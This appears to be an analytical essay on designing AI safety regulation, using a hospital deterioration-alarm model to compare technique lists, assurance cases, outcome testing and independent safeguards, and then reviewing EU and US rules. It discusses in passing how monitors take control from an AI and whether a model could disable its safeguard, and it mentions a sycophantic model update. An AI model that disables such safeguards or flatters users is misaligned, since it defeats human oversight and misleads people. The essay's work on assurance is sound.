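The failure rate required of a model depends on how it is used. Suppose a hospital wants a model to monitor patients' heart rate, breathing and oxygen levels, and to sound an alarm when someone gets dangerously worse. Each deterioration is a demand on the model, which fails if it doesn't sound the alarm. If the hospital expects 300 demands a year and will accept fewer than three failures, the model must fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. On a rehabilitation ward with only 30 demands a year, the same tolerance would give the same model a limit of 1 in 10.

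Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, within a defined operating domain. She compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for "generic" vehicles. She describes a domain by its application, the people involved, how harm could arise, the groups that need protection and the assets at risk. For the hospital alarm, the domain might be adults on general wards with certain types of sensor, so a children's ward would need its own assessment.

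Her method still requires an estimate of how likely each hazard is, which she leaves to other research. In one of her examples, a language model's biased answers have "critical" severity and a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, a range as wide as two integrity levels. A regulator can grade severity without knowing the likelihood, but must estimate how often demands will occur to derive a permitted failure rate.

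### Four ways to demand more rigor

Once the hospital has its limit of 1 in 100, the regulator needs a rule that makes developers respect it.

| Design | What the developer submits | What the regulator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Required techniques | Records of every technique on a list | Whether the records are complete and genuine |
| Assurance case | An argument, with evidence, that the alarm is safe enough for this ward | Whether each step follows and the evidence supports it |
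| Measured outcomes | The model, with results on recordings of real deteriorations | The failure rate, by running the model on other recordings |
| Limited reliance | A design with a separate safeguard, and evidence of how often both fail | Whether the model can disable the safeguard, and how often both fail together |

### Requiring a list of techniques

A list for the hospital alarm might require two clinicians to label every training recording and testers to try the model on noisy sensor data. A developer could do all this and still deliver a model that misses 1 in 20 deteriorations, and an inspector who checked only the records of this work would approve it.

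In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) explain why such lists are poorly suited to machine learning. If a committee added AI techniques to the existing tables, it couldn't check that they were as effective as the software techniques at the same level, because the tables don't quantify effectiveness. Adler and Klaes note that models for common classification tasks get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 inputs wrong, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. The hospital's limit lies in the middle of that range. Some of the spread comes from differences between tasks, but an inspector who knows only that the developer followed good practice can't tell whether the model meets the limit.

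Thomas thought that integrity levels damage safety. Developers can't show that they have met the target failure rates, so they concentrate on satisfying the standard instead of making the product safe.

Lists do have advantages. Inspectors can check records quickly, and they will usually agree on whether two clinicians labeled each recording. Adler and Klaes, who prefer assurance cases, concede that checklists take less reasoning and can be faster and cheaper. A list also sets minimum requirements that a persuasive developer can't argue away. For example, after OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a regulator could require every chatbot developer to test for sycophancy without knowing how that test ranks against other evaluations.

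None of these advantages requires a longer list of techniques at higher tiers. The lack of evidence becomes a problem when a regulator reserves an expensive technique for the upper tiers and assumes it lowers the failure rate to the required level.

An assessor can also grade the quality of a developer's process instead of checking whether each step was done. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, give outside assessors interview questions and a rubric of best practices for every stage of a system's life. They tried these on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each system. They did not try to show that a better process causes better results, which they say would take long studies across many fields. Until those studies exist, a regulator can't convert a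 high score into a failure rate.

### Asking for an assurance case

With an assurance case, developers choose their own techniques but have to argue that these are sufficient. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build one in six stages: defining the model's role in the larger system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers fill in a template that connects their evidence to a claim and states their assumptions.

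For the hospital alarm, the top claim would be that the model misses fewer than 1 in 100 deteriorations on this ward. Supporting claims might be that clinicians agreed on what counts as a deterioration, that the recordings cover the patients the ward admits, and that the ward uses the same sensors as the tests. Hawkins and colleagues take the acceptable risk from the safety analysis of the whole system, so developers don't choose the 1 in 100 limit, and a regulator can still set it according to the stakes.

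Adler and Klaes would first ask whether conventional software could reasonably do the job and whether the system limits the consequences when the model fails. The developer would then argue that the model fails as rarely as reasonably practicable, and rarely enough to meet the target. Measurements attached to the argument's assumptions would show users when one stops being true. For example, if the argument assumes that sensors drop out less than 1% of the time, the hospital can log the dropouts and tell the developer when they reach 3%.

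Such monitoring matters because conditions on a ward can change without any change to the model. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. These models are highly sensitive to admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity.

An assurance case requires less general knowledge than a list. To justify putting a technique on a list, a committee needs to know that it works for most systems in the tier, whereas a developer writing an assurance case has to show only that it worked for this model and these patients. That is a large advantage because the results of planted-defect experiments varied so much from one model to another. But assurance cases only organize evidence, as Adler and Klaes acknowledge, and somebody still has to produce it. If nobody knows how many wrong labels the two clinicians missed, the assurance case lacks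 that evidence.

The regulator also has to decide whether to believe the argument. If it depends on ten independent assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is false (1 − 0.99¹⁰). In practice, nobody knows how likely each assumption is to be true. Adler and Klaes cite a review that found "no plausible justification" for relying on existing methods of calculating confidence in such arguments when deciding which critical systems to deploy. Two auditors may therefore reach different verdicts on the same case.

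Few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to write or audit these arguments. Suppliers may withhold details that an auditor would need in order to find a counterargument. The developer, who usually knows the model best, also has the most to gain from a favorable verdict.

### Measuring the outcome

Thomas wanted a much stricter starting point, where only an independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing would be acceptable evidence that a system meets a safety requirement. Anyone offering less would have to make the compromise explicit, get the main stakeholders to agree, and settle in advance who would be liable for an accident.

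Testing can establish that the hospital alarm meets its limit, but a proof can't, because nobody has a complete formal definition of a deteriorating patient. About 300 recordings of deteriorations, each from a different patient, are enough if the model catches every one. The regulator can keep the recordings secret and run the test without knowing how the developer built the model.

However, a test this small would reject many good models. A model that misses 1 in 200 deteriorations, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. With 3,000 recordings, the regulator could allow up to 20 misses, and a model exactly at the limit would still pass less than 5% of the time. The better model would pass about 92% of the time. A fair test may therefore need ten times the minimum number of recordings, or as many deteriorations as ten such hospitals see in a year.

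The regulator must also limit false alarms. If they lead nurses to ignore 1 in 20 real alarms, that alone causes five times as many missed deteriorations as the hospital allows.

A model can pass the test and still cause more harm than expected. The hospital based its limit on 300 deteriorations a year. If there are 900, a model that misses just under 1 in 100 will leave almost nine patients a year without an alarm, instead of almost three. Thomas wanted operators to withdraw a system when early use contradicts the assumptions in its safety case, and to reassess it before using it again. For systems that could affect the public, he also wanted an independent party to hold the development and operating records, so that accident investigators could read them.

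When the stakes are higher, the regulator won't have enough recordings. A limit of 1 miss in 10,000 would require about 30,000 recordings without a miss, which would take one hospital a century to collect. Hospitals could pool their recordings, but the regulator would then have to check that the mixture resembles each ward well enough. Without such data, Thomas's rule amounts to a ban unless everyone agrees to a compromise. A ban may be the right decision, but the regulator should impose it openly rather than by setting a target that can't be tested.

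### Relying on the model less

A regulator can limit how much depends on a model instead of demanding a better one. Winther and Fredriksen argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025) that using AI safely often doesn't require the AI itself to be safe. For example, a car can use AI for smoother cruise control if a separate system with radar and simple rules prevents collisions. If the AI performs badly, the collision system may activate too often, which makes the car less reliable but not unsafe.

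The hospital could similarly keep a conventional threshold alarm, which sounds whenever a patient's heart rate or oxygen level crosses a fixed limit. The model could add alarms but never silence one. Suppose the model misses 1 in 10 deteriorations and so does the threshold alarm. A patient goes unnoticed only if both miss, so

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(threshold alarm misses, given that the model has missed).

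If the failures are independent, the model and the threshold alarm both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of deteriorations, or 1 in 100, which is the hospital's limit. If the alarm misses 20% of the deteriorations that the model misses, the result is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, or 1 in 50. If it misses all of them, the result is 1 in 10, and the alarm adds nothing.

Testing the threshold alarm by itself won't reveal this overlap, because the alarm could miss 10% of deteriorations overall while missing 20% of those the model misses and about 9% of the rest. On a ward, a loose sensor can make both alarms miss a deterioration. Some heart drugs keep the pulse from rising as a patient gets worse, which could mislead the model and keep the pulse below the threshold alarm's fixed limit.

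Any saving in tests also depends on the two alarms' misses being independent. Showing with 95% confidence that one alarm misses fewer than 1 in 10 deteriorations takes 29 recordings without a miss, so testing both alarms separately takes 58. Testers who don't want to assume independence have to test the alarms together, which again takes about 300 recordings, so the safeguard helps the hospital meet its limit but doesn't reduce the testing needed to show that it does.

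Developers can make overlap less likely by giving the safeguard its own sensors and keeping it simple enough for engineers to analyze completely. Winther and Fredriksen accept that their approach adds the work of documenting independence. In their easier case, a plant already has a separate safety function that engineers have assured, and the developer has to show only that the new AI can't interfere with it. In the harder case, the ordinary control software also kept the plant safe. The developer then has to show that a monitor will take control away from the AI in time, that the old software can avoid danger from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old software fail.

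Hospitals may also count on a nurse as the safeguard. Hawkins and colleagues allow for human fallback when setting a model's requirements, but warn about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. If nurses check patients less often after the hospital installs the model, the safeguard becomes weaker, and figures from before the installation would overstate how well it works.

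Limits on reliance can also make a system less useful. In Adler and Klaes's example, capping the speed and force of a robot gripper that works beside people reduces the danger but slows the work. Some systems have no simple safeguard. A fixed threshold can detect low oxygen, but nobody has a comparable rule for detecting bad medical advice in a chatbot's fluent answer.

### Raising the requirements without a ranking

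A regulator can combine these designs. For hospital alarms, a short list of cheap checks could apply at every tier, and an assurance case could explain why the test recordings represent the ward. The other requirements could become stricter as the permitted failure rate falls:

| Permitted failures | Test | Role of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 10 | At least 29 recordings without a miss, run by the developer | May replace the threshold alarm |
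| Fewer than 1 in 100 | At least 299 recordings without a miss, kept and run by the regulator | May replace the threshold alarm |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | No practical test of the model | May only add alarms to a safeguard that meets the limit without it |

These tiers are illustrative, but they show that requirements can become stricter as the stakes rise without anyone ranking interpretability checks against stress tests. Developers could use either, or both, to improve their chances of passing.

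### What current rules ask for

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), EU law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Grading systems by risk fits Khlaaf's emphasis on intended use, and grading by capability is a substitute when a model's developer can't foresee every use.

The EU AI Act, as published in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, provide for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance and suited to the system's intended purpose. This resembles a rule on measured outcomes, but the Act sets no numerical threshold, such as 1 in 100, and does not rank techniques. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail.

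These duties will take effect later than planned. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that standalone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and others until August 2028. The duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight have not changed. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says the EU has only given itself more time.

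For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act does name a technique, adversarial testing, which developers must conduct and document as part of their evaluations. The code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 suggests further methods, including benchmarks, experiments on how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, and tests on models with planted defects. It also lists filtering of training data as an example of a safeguard. Developers choose and document the methods that suit their model and the risk, so the code is closer to an assurance case than to a list of techniques. Neither the Act nor the code estimates how much risk any of these techniques removes. Adler and Klaes had already noticed that the Act's original proposal assumed, without stating it, that the measures for each risk class are effective and worth the effort.

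Some companies' frameworks also name techniques. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic required red-teaming for models at AI Safety Level 3 to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help with catastrophic misuse. Tying the technique to a result is better than only requiring its use, although Anthropic put no number on "highly unlikely". In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. It gave examples of safeguards and had an internal group judge whether a model's safeguards were sufficient.

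The US commitments of September 2026 focus on who checks the companies' models and controls. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four layers the companies agreed to. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The quoted passages do not specify assurance techniques or acceptable failure rates.

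The companies now have to fill in some of that detail. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They are to hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, a month before the standards are due. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

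The auditors are supposed to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully confirm that a data filter is operating as intended even if it removes almost no risk, just as an inspector could confirm that two clinicians labeled every recording for an alarm that misses 1 in 20 patients. The companies could avoid this problem by including a required result in each minimum standard, such as the largest share of planted defects that an evaluation may miss. The auditors could then measure whether the control achieves that result.
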